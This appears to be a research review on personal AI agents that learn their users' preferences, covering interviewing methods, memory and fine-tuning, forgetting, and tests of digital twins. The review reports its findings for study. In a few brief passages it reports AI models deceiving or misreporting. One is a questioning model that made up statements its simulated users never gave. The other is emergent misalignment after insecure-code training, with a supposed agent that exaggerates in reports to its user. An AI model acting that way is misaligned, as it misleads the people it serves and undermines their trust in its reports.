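Older active learning programs usually picked their questions from a fixed pool, but language models can write new ones. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-4 and 388 people, who had five minutes each. The topics were which online articles a person would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked some participants open questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and gave a third group invented cases to judge. Other participants wrote down their preferences without being questioned. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases.

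Interviews gave better predictions than written instructions in six out of ten settings, and people found them no more demanding. Yes-or-no questions helped on all three subjects, although the sample was too small to be sure about the one involving a loaf of bread. The written instructions sometimes misled the model. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. People often can't state the rule they follow, so an agent that asks only for rules will learn some that its user doesn't follow.

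GPT-4 had no explicit measure of how useful a question would be, and Choudhury and colleagues added one. In their system, a language model lists hypotheses that fit the answers so far and drafts several questions. The system then estimates the answer to each question under each hypothesis and asks the question with the highest expected information gain. In Twenty Questions, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 45% to 93% at guessing animals and from 45% to 86% at guessing celebrities.

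Much of that improvement came from filtering out hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers. The models proposed these regularly, and without the filter GPT-4o guessed only 25% of the animals. A personal agent could also contradict its user's earlier answers, and she might not notice that it had forgotten her second answer by the time it asked its sixth question.

Choudhury and colleagues ran a second test on film tastes, which are vaguer than animals. They wrote 200 profiles of film fans and had a language model answer five multiple-choice questions as each fan. The full method led to better film recommendations than plain prompting. A version that chose questions only for their unpredictable answers, ignoring noise, brought no improvement.

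An agent can also use what it knows about other people. Users who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, so one answer can settle several questions. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, trained a small statistical model to learn such correlations from complete profiles of how users want an assistant to answer, such as how formally or thoroughly. For each new user, the system asked five questions and inferred the rest of the profile. On a scale where a generic answer scores 0 and an answer written with full knowledge of the user scores 100, the system averaged 80.8, compared with 68.5 for a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions.

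However, an assistant that asked nothing and assumed everyone had average preferences scored between 72 and 82, depending on the subject, so the five questions added only about five points. Choosing them adaptively rather than at random saved roughly one question per user. Most of the benefit came from knowing which preferences tend to go together. This is far short of Gwern's exponential improvement, perhaps partly because most of these users cared about few criteria, typically two to four each.

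These users, like the film fans, were simulated. Li and colleagues tried replacing their human participants with GPT-4 playing invented people, and found that this worked well for articles and email addresses but not for moral reasoning. So results about tone and film taste may carry over to real users better than results about values would.

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams et al., 2026) used real people's answers from the American and British parts of the World Values Survey. Its system picks the question that should best predict a person's other answers, which is closer to measuring usefulness than counting every bit of information. It stops when the best remaining question's expected benefit is only a small fraction of the first question's. On average, it asked 8.1 of 131 questions and achieved 93.5% of the accuracy gain from using a person's whole history. The first question alone achieved 43.5%.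 Standard adaptive testing, which places everyone on a single scale, reached at most 42%.

Those percentages represent small gains in accuracy. The lead over standard testing was 1.65 percentage points, which would put the whole improvement at roughly three points. Guessing the most common answer already works for much of the survey. On a second survey, about world views and opinions, the system asked a quarter of the available questions and kept 62.5% of the improvement. The program also looked up answers that respondents had given years earlier, so nobody actually took an eight-question interview. Xu and colleagues add that people's stated values predict their behaviour only modestly, so an agent would still need records of what its user does.

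### Gwern's interview prompt

Gwern guesses that it takes perhaps thousands of bits to describe how one person's personality and values differ from another's. A yes-or-no question yields at most one bit, so even a perfect interviewer asking five a day would need about 200 days to collect a thousand bits. Gwern expects an agent to ask most of its questions early and eventually settle at a few hard ones a day. An open question can draw out much more information, but it is harder to choose because nobody can list all the possible replies.

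Gwern's interview prompt gets round this by having a language model imagine a few of them. In the version in Gwern and Mastroianni's *2025 Inkhaven Writing Interview*, the model summarises an interview with Gwern and drafts at least 20 follow-up questions. For each question, it imagines three answers Gwern might give and what it would ask next, then scores these by how interesting or informative they are. It uses the scores to pick five questions. Gwern developed the prompt while suggesting questions for a podcast interview with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. That longer version, in *10 Questions for Joseph Henrich*, starts with a summary of Henrich's career, influences and critics, and asks for questions that would suit nobody else. One of the resulting questions was which habit from his aerospace engineering training had helped him understand cultural evolution, and which had been "poisonous".

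The method is a rough version of expected information gain. If the three imagined answers are much alike, the question probably isn't worth asking. But the model doesn't assign probabilities to the answers or allow for unreliable ones. Choudhury and colleagues tested a similar shortcut in Twenty Questions by having the model pick the most informative of their system's candidate questions. GPT-4o then guessed 70% of the animals, compared with 45% under plain prompting and 93% with the full calculation. For the smaller GPT-4o mini, the shortcut improved on plain prompting by only three percentage points.

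Interesting questions may also differ from useful ones. Gemini 3 Pro asked what Gwern's website was meant to make abundant and what it was meant to monopolise. Gwern replied that it makes information abundant, which leaves analysis scarce. This answer would help a model write like Gwern, but not predict whether Gwern would accept a dinner invitation. Gwern has suggested scoring questions more objectively, by how much the answer changes the agent's written profile of its user or by how much it improves the agent's predictions of the user's existing writing. The second score seems safer, since a long and empty answer could add a lot of text to the profile.

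Gwern doubts that prompting alone will produce an ideal interviewer, because a model may imitate a stereotypical psychoanalyst. Standard personality tests aren't ideal either, since they ask everyone the same questions regardless of what is already known about them. *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys* sets out Gwern's alternative, which remains a proposal. Developers would use data from people who had completed many tests to train a model to recognise each person from their answers. They would then search for the shortest sequence of questions that identifies each person, and train an interviewer on these sequences. To cover questions that published tests don't ask, they would have the model invent thousands of people and answer new questions as each of them.

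However, an interviewer can recognise someone without knowing what they value. On a personality test the two go together, because every question is about personality. But when the interviewer can ask anything, the quickest way to identify a person is to ask for a passport number, which reveals nothing about their values.

### The Stanford voting test

*Training AI to Govern for Us* tested interviews on real people in a Stanford class. Thirty undergraduates first voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, knowing only that their teachers were collecting preferences. In class the following week, each student talked to Claude about how they would vote and why. The software saved each student's answers in a file and copied the file word for word into the context window of that student's agent, with no fine-tuning. The agents, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, then voted on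 the same ten proposals.

On average, the agents matched their students on 62% of the votes. Two agents matched all ten.

One of the two perfect scores went to a student who began with a paragraph about labour, gender and inequality. After about twenty questions, she noticed that Claude kept returning to subjects she had already covered, so she told it to ask ten rapid-fire questions that it expected her to find hard. Claude then asked about gun control and healthcare. The other perfect score went to a student who answered only a few questions but told Claude to challenge his replies. Claude periodically summarised what it had gathered from the argument, and he responded to the summaries.

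Other students took different approaches. One answered only five questions, but at length, giving his rule for each subject, the evidence he would accept and the exceptions. He explained that his reasoning about emissions also applied to pollution and deforestation but not to ESG, the practice of judging companies on environmental, social and governance grounds. Another let Claude choose its first ten questions, then asked what it had assumed about him and how it would vote on everything else. This was the student whose agent told him that he wanted transparency rather than restrictions. A fifth student skipped the questions and had Claude write her a "constitution" based on the newsletters she followed. This method would work badly for anyone who reads people they disagree with.

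Hall and colleagues think that hard questions and debate are probably the way forward, though they say that the methods need repeated tests. They put the odds of two perfect scores at about 1 in 4,600 if the agents had been flipping coins. The correct figure is nearer 1 in 2,500. If one agent has probability $q$ of matching all ten votes, the probability that at least two out of thirty do so is

$$1 - (1-q)^{30} - 30q(1-q)^{29},$$

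and a coin-flipping agent has $q = 0.5^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024.

But the agents did better than coins, so this is the wrong comparison. With 62% agreement on each vote, $q$ is $0.62^{10}$, or about 1 in 119, and the chance of at least two perfect scores rises to about 1 in 38. This also assumes that all thirty students were equally easy to predict. Some presumably held more consistent views than others, and an agent that is right 80% of the time will get a perfect score about one time in nine. Two perfect scores would therefore not be very surprising even if all the teaching methods worked equally well.

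The students also chose their own methods, so the two winners may simply have been more engaged or more predictable than their classmates, and the evidence for their techniques is weak. Even the 62% is hard to interpret, because if most of the class voted the same way, an agent that ignored its student and followed the majority could have done as well. A better experiment would assign the methods at random and test each agent on far more than ten votes.

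### How questions go wrong

Asking users what they want can lead an agent to serve them worse than if it hadn't asked. Bose and colleagues cite PrefDisco, a benchmark in which leading models tried to find out what users wanted before answering them. In 29% of attempts, the model's answer suited the user less well than a generic one.

Questions tend to cluster on a few topics, as two of the five Stanford students independently noticed. Following up on what the user just said is easy and feels natural, but the agent may already be able to predict the reply. Calculating each question's information gain should prevent this, provided the agent keeps track of earlier answers. An agent can also ask everyone the same questions. In one medical task, the model that Bose and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning opened with the same three questions for eight users with entirely different preferences,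 and none of the questions concerned anything these users cared about. Yes-or-no answers also leave out how strongly the user feels, a gap the Stanford class discovered when the students' agents went on to bargain in a simulated legislature.

Leading questions are harder to spot because they produce clear answers. Suppose half of all users want their agent to soften blunt emails, and it asks, "You'd like me to keep things friendly, wouldn't you?" If 95% of the users who want this say yes, and so do 80% of those who don't, the answer gives only about 0.04 bits of information about what the user wants. An agent that takes each yes at face value will treat the answer as far more informative than it is. Bose and colleagues found an extreme case when they simulated users who elaborated on every answer. The model trained by reinforcement learning made up earlier statements by the user, and the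 simulated user went along with them. A tired person might also go along. Asking for the user's view before offering a guess would help, as would sometimes reversing the question.

An interview can also create preferences instead of revealing existing ones. Li and colleagues tested for this by comparing people GPT-4 had interviewed with people who had only written instructions, and the two groups judged the test cases in much the same way. This is reassuring for five-minute interviews about email addresses, but a comparison between groups would have missed people who changed their minds in opposite directions. The Stanford students had voted before their interviews, so some of the 38% of votes that didn't match may have come from students whose views changed during the interview.

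Someone who has never thought about shareholder proposals has to form an opinion somehow, and there is nothing wrong with doing so in conversation. But the agent both writes the questions and acts on the answers, so a slight slant in its questions can affect everything it does afterwards. Bayes' rule, as used here, also assumes that the user's preferences stay fixed while the agent asks about them. If a question changes what she wants, the agent will record the new preference as one she already had. The agent could ask again two weeks later, in different words and without reminding her of her first answer. This would catch many of the answers she made up on the spot, but if the agent had persuaded her, she might well give the same answer again.

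## Storing and updating what the agent has learned

When a user answers a question or corrects a mistake, the agent has to store what it learns. Suppose a woman edits her agent's draft reply to an old friend. She cuts the cheerful opening, and she deletes an offer to meet on Friday because she spends Fridays looking after her father. The agent could learn that she writes plainly and isn't free on Fridays. A developer can store such lessons in a profile that the model reads in every session, in a memory that the software searches when a task comes up, or in the model's weights.

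### Three places to keep a model of the user

| | What it costs | What it loses | Can the user read and correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | The model rereads all of it in every session | Whatever the summary leaves out | Yes |
| Searchable memory | Cheap storage, plus a search before each task | Whatever the search fails to find | Yes, one record at a time |
| Weights | Training, and a separate copy or add-on for each user | Exact details, and sometimes older skills | No, except by testing the model and training it again |

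Profiles and searchable memories both work by adding text to the prompt. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) calls this the most widely deployed form of personalisation. The text can get long. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins, which are language models that use data about a particular person to answer as that person would. They gave each twin its human's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters or roughly 30,000 tokens, which the model had to process before it could answer a new question.

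A profile can improve with use even if the weights never change. In a system for recommending news and books, Li, Van den Burg and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling User Agency in Scalable Content Recommendations with Large Language Models*, had a language model guess what interest lay behind each item a user had opened, and then group the guesses into a list. One example profile had 25 entries, among them "Federal Reserve Monetary Policy" and "Sports Personality Legal Scandals". The system scores a new item $c$ by how closely it resembles each interest $d_k$:

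$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k w_k \, \text{sim}(d_k, c).$$

The system fits the weights $w_k$ to the user's past clicks. The language model then repeatedly rewrites the list, using the items the system ranked wrongly, and the system keeps the version that best predicts held-out clicks. If the user deletes the entry on sports scandals, her recommendations change, because the score depends only on the list. This gives users more control than ChatGPT does, but such control is harder to achieve for an agent that writes email, because no simple formula connects a line in the profile to a sentence in the draft.

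A searchable memory keeps the original records. The software turns each one into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then fetches the records closest in meaning to the current task. This needs no training, but *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) points out that the search takes time and the results have to fit in the context window. The search can also miss relevant records. If the woman mentioned her father's Fridays only in a message to her sister, a search for "dinner with Tom" may not find it. Gwern regards retrieval as a stopgap because an agent can't search for something it doesn't know it needs.

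An agent can always draw on lessons stored in its weights, but nobody can search the weights for a particular lesson. *Don't Start Over* (2026) notes another problem, which is that personal parameters work only with the base model they were trained on, so an upgrade means costly retraining. Gwern would therefore keep an append-only log of everything the user and the agent do and treat it as the master copy. Developers could rebuild the profile, the search index or the weights from the log whenever a better model came out. They could also correct the weights by removing an entry from the log and retraining from an earlier copy of the weights. A strictly append-only log doesn't allow removals, though, so it would need an exception for users who want something forgotten.

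### Dynamic evaluation

Gwern favours the weights, and would update them by dynamic evaluation. Suppose the agent trains on the woman's corrected email. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave a 5% chance to the word she actually wrote, its loss on that word is $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3.0 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). If it had given 50%, the loss would have been 0.7. After a chunk of perhaps 128 tokens, the software averages the losses and calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would have raised or lowered the average. It moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the model reads the next chunk with its new weights. The update rule is

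$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L_t(\theta_t), \qquad L_t(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights when the model reads chunk $t$, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the tokens in the chunk, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each step. The software scores each chunk before training on it, so a falling loss means that the model really is predicting new text better.

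Researchers first used dynamic evaluation on recurrent networks, the language models that came before transformers. *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a transformer and cut perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 18.3 to 16.4. A perplexity of 18 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely words. On two tests of predicting single characters, the loss fell from 0.99 to 0.94 bits per character and from 1.08 to 1.04. An older recurrent network had improved more on the first of these tests, from 1.24 to 1.08. Transformers had less to gain, probably because they already pick up many repeated patterns from their context.

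Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation*, ran models of up to a billion parameters through a hundred old books, one after another. A frozen model had a loss of 2.26 nats per token. A model that kept updating its weights without resetting had a loss of 2.23, and one that returned to its original weights at the start of each book had a loss of 2.20. Just after a new book began, the model that never reset often did worse than the frozen one, because it had adapted to the previous book. Similarly, an agent that has spent a week on letters to a divorce lawyer might start writing to its user's niece in the same tone. It's not obvious when the agent should reset, because a person's life has no boundaries as clear as those between books.

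The experiments also showed that updating its weights can let a small model match a larger frozen one, and a model with a short context window match one with a longer window. Gwern argues from this that a personal agent could save money by using a smaller model and a shorter context window. But the benefit of updating was greatest when the books were unlike anything in the model's training. After Rannen-Triki and colleagues had fine-tuned the models on thousands of similar books, updating still helped, but a longer context window was a better use of a fixed amount of computation. Gwern plans to begin by fine-tuning the agent on the user's archive, which would make the user's writing familiar to the model and so remove much of the saving.

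### Learning style but not facts

Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, tested dynamic evaluation on recent models of up to 27 billion parameters, updating only some of the weights in the last quarter of each model's layers. In models with standard attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer look back at earlier tokens, loss over a book fell by 5–8%. One model with a window of about 2,000 tokens had a loss of 3.09 nats per token when frozen and 2.92 with weight updates. Extending the frozen model's window to 32,000 tokens left its loss unchanged, so a few small updates improved prediction of the book's wording more than a sixteenfold increase in context did.

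The updates did not help the models retrieve information. In one test, a model retrieved items from a text of about 4,000 tokens with 84% accuracy when the whole text was in its context window, and 32% when only the second half was. When it first updated its weights on the whole text and then answered from the second half, it scored 31%. Seven other benchmarks gave similar results. Saka concludes that models learn style and vocabulary from the updates. In the woman's case, the agent would learn to drop the cheerful opening but would keep offering people Fridays.

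Even the gain in style depends on the model. Some newer models replace most of their attention layers with layers that update a running memory of the text at every token. Updating the weights of these models lowered their loss by less than 1%, because the memory was already adapting to the text. A developer who builds a personal agent on such a model will gain little from the simple form of dynamic evaluation.

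Developers can also train a model from the start to be good at learning during use. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, chose the initial weights $W_0$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(W_0) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(W_{t-1}),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$ and $W_{t-1}$ are the weights after the updates made so far. Ordinary training minimises $\ell_t(W_0)$ and so takes no account of the updates to come. Their model predicted text of 128,000 tokens as well as one with full attention and processed it 2.7 times as fast. But it found a passkey hidden in the text only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. Its attention window covered the last 8,000 tokens, which is also 6% of the text, so it probably found the key only when the key was still in the window. Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with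 Next-Token Prediction*, did better by changing what each update teaches. Their method improved released models by 2.9 to 4.1 points on a set of long-context tests, so the failure to retrieve may not be permanent.

A developer can store a fact in a model's weights by training on it many times. Saka gave a model twenty passes over each of a hundred facts. The model could then answer 78% of reworded questions in the plain question-and-answer layout used in training. In the usual chat format, it answered 30% of the same questions, compared with 80% when the fact was in the prompt. In another model, storing thirty facts this way cut the score on school mathematics problems from 86.5% to 48.5%. Most of that drop came from answers that left out a required marker, but the model's reasoning also got worse.

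Gwern's explanation is that training stores a fact as a path from one kind of input to one output. If a later question doesn't match that input, the model answers as it did before the training. When the fact is in the context window, the model reprocesses it in many ways as it works, so it has more chances to connect the fact to the question. Two known failures of training fit this explanation. A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions about B, and training on a statement that something is false can fail to teach the "not". Missing the "not" is a serious weakness in an agent whose user writes "I don't eat meat any more".

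The usual remedy is to rewrite each fact in many forms. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) describes a program that picks out the people, places and ideas in a set of documents and has GPT-4 write new text about how they relate. The program turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. Each doubling of the synthetic text raised accuracy on questions about the documents by roughly the same amount. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that training on all the synthetic text gave 80% of the gain from having the documents available while answering.

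The method is riskier when the documents are one person's letters. GPT-4 would write about 350 words for each word of hers, too many for her to check. If GPT-4 misread her joke about leaving her job, the agent would train on dozens of versions of the mistake. The text would also be in GPT-4's style, which could teach the agent to sound like an assistant again.

Similarly, training an agent on a statement of its user's values, such as "I value honesty", might only teach it to repeat the words. Saka trained a model repeatedly on a sentence stating a rule for sorting groups of three numbers. The model could then recite the rule perfectly but applied it no better than chance. Training worked when Saka put the rule in the prompt, recorded how the model sorted new examples, and trained it to give the same answers without the prompt. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it then scored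 0.83, compared with 0.84 with the rule in the prompt. A personal agent may likewise need to train on its user's choices, or on choices worked out from her principles.

Saka recommends storing facts outside the model and adding them to its context, and using the weights for style and for conclusions taught as behaviour. The evidence so far supports this division. The note about Fridays belongs in the profile, where the woman can delete it if her father moves into a care home.

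### Prompting or fine-tuning

The best evidence that fine-tuning imitates people better than prompting comes from a study of literary style. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked graduates of leading American writing programmes and three AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. In blind comparisons, 28 expert readers and 516 others chose between a human imitation and an AI one.

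When the models worked from instructions and examples, the expert readers preferred the human imitations. For style, they chose the AI passage about 29% of the time (an odds ratio of 0.16, where 1 means no preference). After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors, the experts chose the AI passage 74% of the time (an odds ratio of 8.16). An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The median cost per author was \$81, and the amount of text an author had published made almost no difference.

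These results support Gwern's complaint that a chatbot's character interferes with imitation, and that adding more text to the prompt doesn't remove it. They are also good news for users who have written much less than Gwern. But the models date from 2024, and prompting may work better with newer ones. The fine-tuned model beat other people's imitations, not the authors' own work. And published books are carefully revised, whereas most people's archives consist of hurried messages.

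The experiment tested style, but a personal agent also has to make decisions. Prompting does poorly here too. The answers of Peng and colleagues' twins had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those of their humans. It is unclear whether fine-tuning would do better. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 people, but it was mainly tested on how well it predicted the spread of answers in a group. A model can pass that test and still be wrong about most individuals. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds that training a model on one user takes a lot of that user's data and may overfit, meaning the model learns accidents of the data as if they were habits.

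Developers can also combine the methods. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ProPerSim*, built a household assistant that searched its memory of past suggestions and also trained on its user's ratings. Each suggestion could earn up to four points, for content, frequency, timing and manner. The average rose over time from 2.2 to 3.3 across 32 simulated users, but this result doesn't separate the effect of training from that of memory.

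Gwern plans to test fine-tuning with a prototype called the "Gwern Branwen Transformer". The model would have fewer than 100 billion parameters, and its gigabyte of training text would include more than a million chat replies, about ten million words from Gwern's website, and posts from other sites. Gwern could later add emails, flashcards and personality tests. After a first round of training, the model would annotate the archive with summaries and notes on what each passage meant, then train again on the annotated version. Gwern would also keep several versions of the model, have them write questions, and score each version by how well it predicted Gwern's answers. A new version would then replace the worst one.

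Rewriting the whole archive at the scale of the GPT-4 experiment would be impractical. A gigabyte of text is roughly 250 million tokens, and 350 times that is nearly 90 billion. At the \$25 per million tokens that Chakrabarty and colleagues assumed for fine-tuning, one training pass would cost more than \$2 million. Training on rented or owned hardware could be much cheaper, but Gwern would probably still have to choose which writings to rewrite.

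The plan's main measure of progress is the model's loss on recent comments it hasn't seen. This is convenient because AI agents can try changes and keep those that lower the loss. But Saka's models lowered their loss by picking up vocabulary and tone, so a falling loss wouldn't show that the model had learned Gwern's judgement. Gwern also has a better test in mind, which is to give the model one sentence, such as "Why pay toilets are not a public good", and see whether it writes an essay that Gwern would publish unchanged.

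### What updating costs

To train on a passage, the software runs the model forwards to get its predictions and then backwards to get the gradient. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, because at each layer it calculates how both the weights and the inputs affected the loss. Training on a passage therefore takes about three times as much computation as only reading it.

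Gwern also wants to train several separate models for each user, so that the agent can ask a question where the models disagree. Running three models, each as large as the frozen one, would take about nine times as much compute as running the frozen one alone. Gwern gives a figure of more than six times, which is true but too low to be a useful estimate, because the three backward passes alone take six times as much.

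A developer can reduce this by training on less of the text or by changing fewer layers. If the agent has $n$ models, trains on a fraction $f$ of what it reads, and runs the backward pass through a fraction $b$ of the layers, the cost relative to one frozen model is roughly

$$C \approx n(1 + 2fb).$$

A model that trains on everything it reads but changes only the last quarter of its layers should need 1.5 times as much compute as a frozen model. Saka measured 1.34 to 1.49 times. If the agent also trains on only a fifth of what it reads, three models need about 3.3 times as much compute as one frozen model, and nearly all of that comes from running three models instead of one. A developer could avoid most of the extra compute by using one model for routine work and consulting the others on hard decisions. Gwern also expects each model could be smaller than its frozen competitor.

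The formula leaves out the cost of running different, changing weights for each user, which may matter more. A company can keep its hardware busy by running one frozen model for many users at once, but this is harder when each user has different weights. Models also store intermediate results to avoid reprocessing earlier text, and every update makes these slightly out of date. Gwern argues that falling prices will soon make up for the difference, and cites an estimate that algorithms became about three times as efficient per year. That will make personal agents affordable sooner, but frozen models get cheaper at the same rate, so the price ratio between the two will stay the same.

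Low-rank adapters, often called LoRA, solve part of the problem of separate weights. The developer freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product the model adds to it:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter contains 131,072, less than 1% as many. A company can keep one shared model in memory and attach a small adapter for each user. Some methods save more space by sharing parts of the adapters between users, though *Aplaud* (2026) notes that this sharing reduces accuracy.

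Gwern suggests starting with adapters and moving to full fine-tuning once a user has produced more data than an adapter can hold. In Rannen-Triki and colleagues' experiments, adapters did somewhat worse than full updating and much better than no updating. But in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), Marek, Cho and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics and found that the adapter learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning. They used the same very low learning rate for every method, which may have put the adapter at a disadvantage.

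### Forgetting

Training a model on new material can damage what it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a personal agent might get better at its user's emails but worse at arithmetic. Gwern considers this problem largely solved, because large models have room to store new lessons without overwriting old ones, and developers can mix a little old data into the new (replay). Gwern puts the overhead as low as 5%.

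Marek and colleagues' results mostly support this. They added a second term to the training objective,

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the training protects old abilities. They didn't need the original data, because a language model can generate text that resembles what it trained on. A tiny model that learned four tasks in turn lost the earlier ones completely under ordinary training and kept them all with replay. Replay also nearly eliminated forgetting when they taught a billion-parameter chat model a language for designing computer chips.

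However, replaying a public dataset, which Gwern suggests for developers who lack the original data, can make forgetting worse. In one experiment, Marek and colleagues trained the chat model to predict text from such a dataset, and it forgot more than it did with no replay at all, perhaps because the dataset was one more new thing to learn. The same data worked well when they used it to penalise the model for any change in its predictions compared with a frozen copy of itself.

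Replay also can't prevent forgetting when a model has no spare capacity. When Marek and colleagues trained a very small model on an enormous amount of text, every improvement in its Spanish made its English worse. Companies often train small models for a long time to make them cheap to run, which makes those models tempting for an affordable personal agent. Larger models forgot less in these tests, as Gwern says. But *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which forgetting got worse as models grew from one billion to seven billion parameters. It also cites work showing that a model's average score can stay steady while its performance on particular examples drops sharply.

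Han, Song and Park (2026) dispute the claim more directly in *A Deafening Silence*. They write that further training "inevitably" causes forgetting, and trace much of it to tokens that never appear in the new data. The model's parameters for producing those tokens drift while it trains on other tokens. Changing the training procedure removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven of their eight experimental settings, and combining that change with replay removed about 80% in one case. An archive of personal email in English is the kind of data that would cause this drift, because it contains hardly any computer code or Chinese.

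Gwern's claim therefore looks about right for a large model with spare capacity and carefully designed replay, but too optimistic for a cheap model. The experiments also involved only one round of training or a short series of tasks, whereas a personal agent would update its weights every day for years.

An agent must also remember what its user taught it months ago, which should be easier because the log holds the exact data to replay. But sometimes the agent should forget. If the woman's father moves into a care home, replaying last year's messages will keep teaching the agent that she is busy on Fridays. The training data would need dates, and the agent would need a way to tell an expired lesson from one the user hasn't repeated.

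### Unintended changes of character

Fine-tuning can change much more than the developer intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model also began giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Gwern cites a newer result in which training a model only to be helpful may have had a similar effect. A user's archive could contain comparable material. For example, a salesman's emails might teach an agent to exaggerate, and it might then exaggerate in messages to his doctor or in its reports to him.

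Training can also fail to carry over to situations where the developer wants it to apply. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An agent trained on email might sound exactly like its user in email but fall back on the assistant's judgement when it negotiates a rent increase. The user would have little warning, because the emails are the part of the agent's work that she reads.

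Training a model strongly on one rule can also make it worse at following others. When Saka trained an adapter on the correct answers at four times the gentler rate, the adapter learned its sorting rule almost perfectly, but its score for following a different rule given in the prompt fell from 0.77 to 0.59. A personal agent trained this way could follow what it learned earlier instead of the user's current instructions.

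Developers can guard against some of this. They can train the agent to predict only its user's words, so that it doesn't learn to write like the strangers who email her. They can leave out drafts that she approved without changes, since she may not have read them, and training on them would teach the agent to imitate itself. Gwern also suggests letting the agent talk to a copy of itself until the conversation turns strange, then having the user write better replies from that point. Saka would test the model on unrelated tasks before accepting each lasting change to its weights. For a personal agent, these tests should include situations that rarely come up in its user's email, such as spending her money or refusing a request from her family. The developer should also keep the previous weights in case the updated model fails.

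## Testing whether the agent matches the person

An agent can store everything its user has taught it and still choose badly for her, so evaluators have to compare its choices with hers. The simplest way is to count how often the two match, but an agent with no information about her can score well.

### Why agreement can mislead

Suppose 100 people say whether they trust their doctor, and 75 say yes. A model that predicts yes for everyone is right 75% of the time but doesn't distinguish between them. Another model predicts no for 30 people, correctly identifying 15 of the 25 who said no and misjudging 15 who said yes. It is also right 75% of the time, although it has learned something about who distrusts doctors.

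Correlation across people distinguishes the two models. Researchers take one question and measure how closely the model's answers for different people track those people's real answers. A score of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The model that predicted 30 noes scores 0.38, while the model that always predicts yes scores 0 because its answers never vary.

Researchers can also run the same language model with no information about the person, or with only a few demographic facts. If this generic version is right 75% of the time and the personal agent is right 76% of the time, the personal data has added one percentage point of accuracy.

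People don't always agree with themselves either, so many studies ask them the same questions again after two weeks. Dividing the agent's accuracy by the person's own consistency gives the normalised accuracy. This is fairer to the agent, but it doesn't remove the original problem. If people repeat their answer to the doctor question 80% of the time, the model that always says yes has a normalised accuracy of 94%. A more informative figure subtracts the generic model's accuracy first:

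$$\text{share of possible gain} = \frac{A_{\text{agent}} - A_{\text{generic}}}{A_{\text{retest}} - A_{\text{generic}}}.$$

An agent scores 0 if it does no better than the generic model, and 1 if it predicts a person's answers as well as her own earlier answers do. An agent could in principle score above 1. For example, someone who randomly says yes nine times out of ten will match her own earlier answer 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), but a model that always predicts yes will match it 90% of the time.

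### Twins of a thousand interviewed people

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reported the most encouraging early result. The researchers recruited 1,052 Americans, chosen to resemble the country in age, race, education and politics. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours, using a script that sociologists had written for another project and adding its own follow-up questions. It asked about the person's life story and their views on subjects such as policing. The researchers put each full transcript, about 6,500 words on average, in GPT-4o's prompt and told the model to answer as that person.

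The twins and the people answered the same 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. They also completed a personality questionnaire and played five economic games, in which the people could win real money. The people repeated everything two weeks later. On the survey, the twins matched their person's answers 69% of the time, while people matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of 85%. Twins that knew only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 71% on the same measure. The interviews made no significant difference to the size of the twins' errors in the games.

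*Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of people's personalities, calls this the strongest evidence so far that a model can match a particular person, but notes that the test was narrow. Nobody talked with the twins, nobody who knew the people judged their twins, and the study didn't follow anyone over a longer period. The twins also never did anything on a person's behalf that had consequences for that person.

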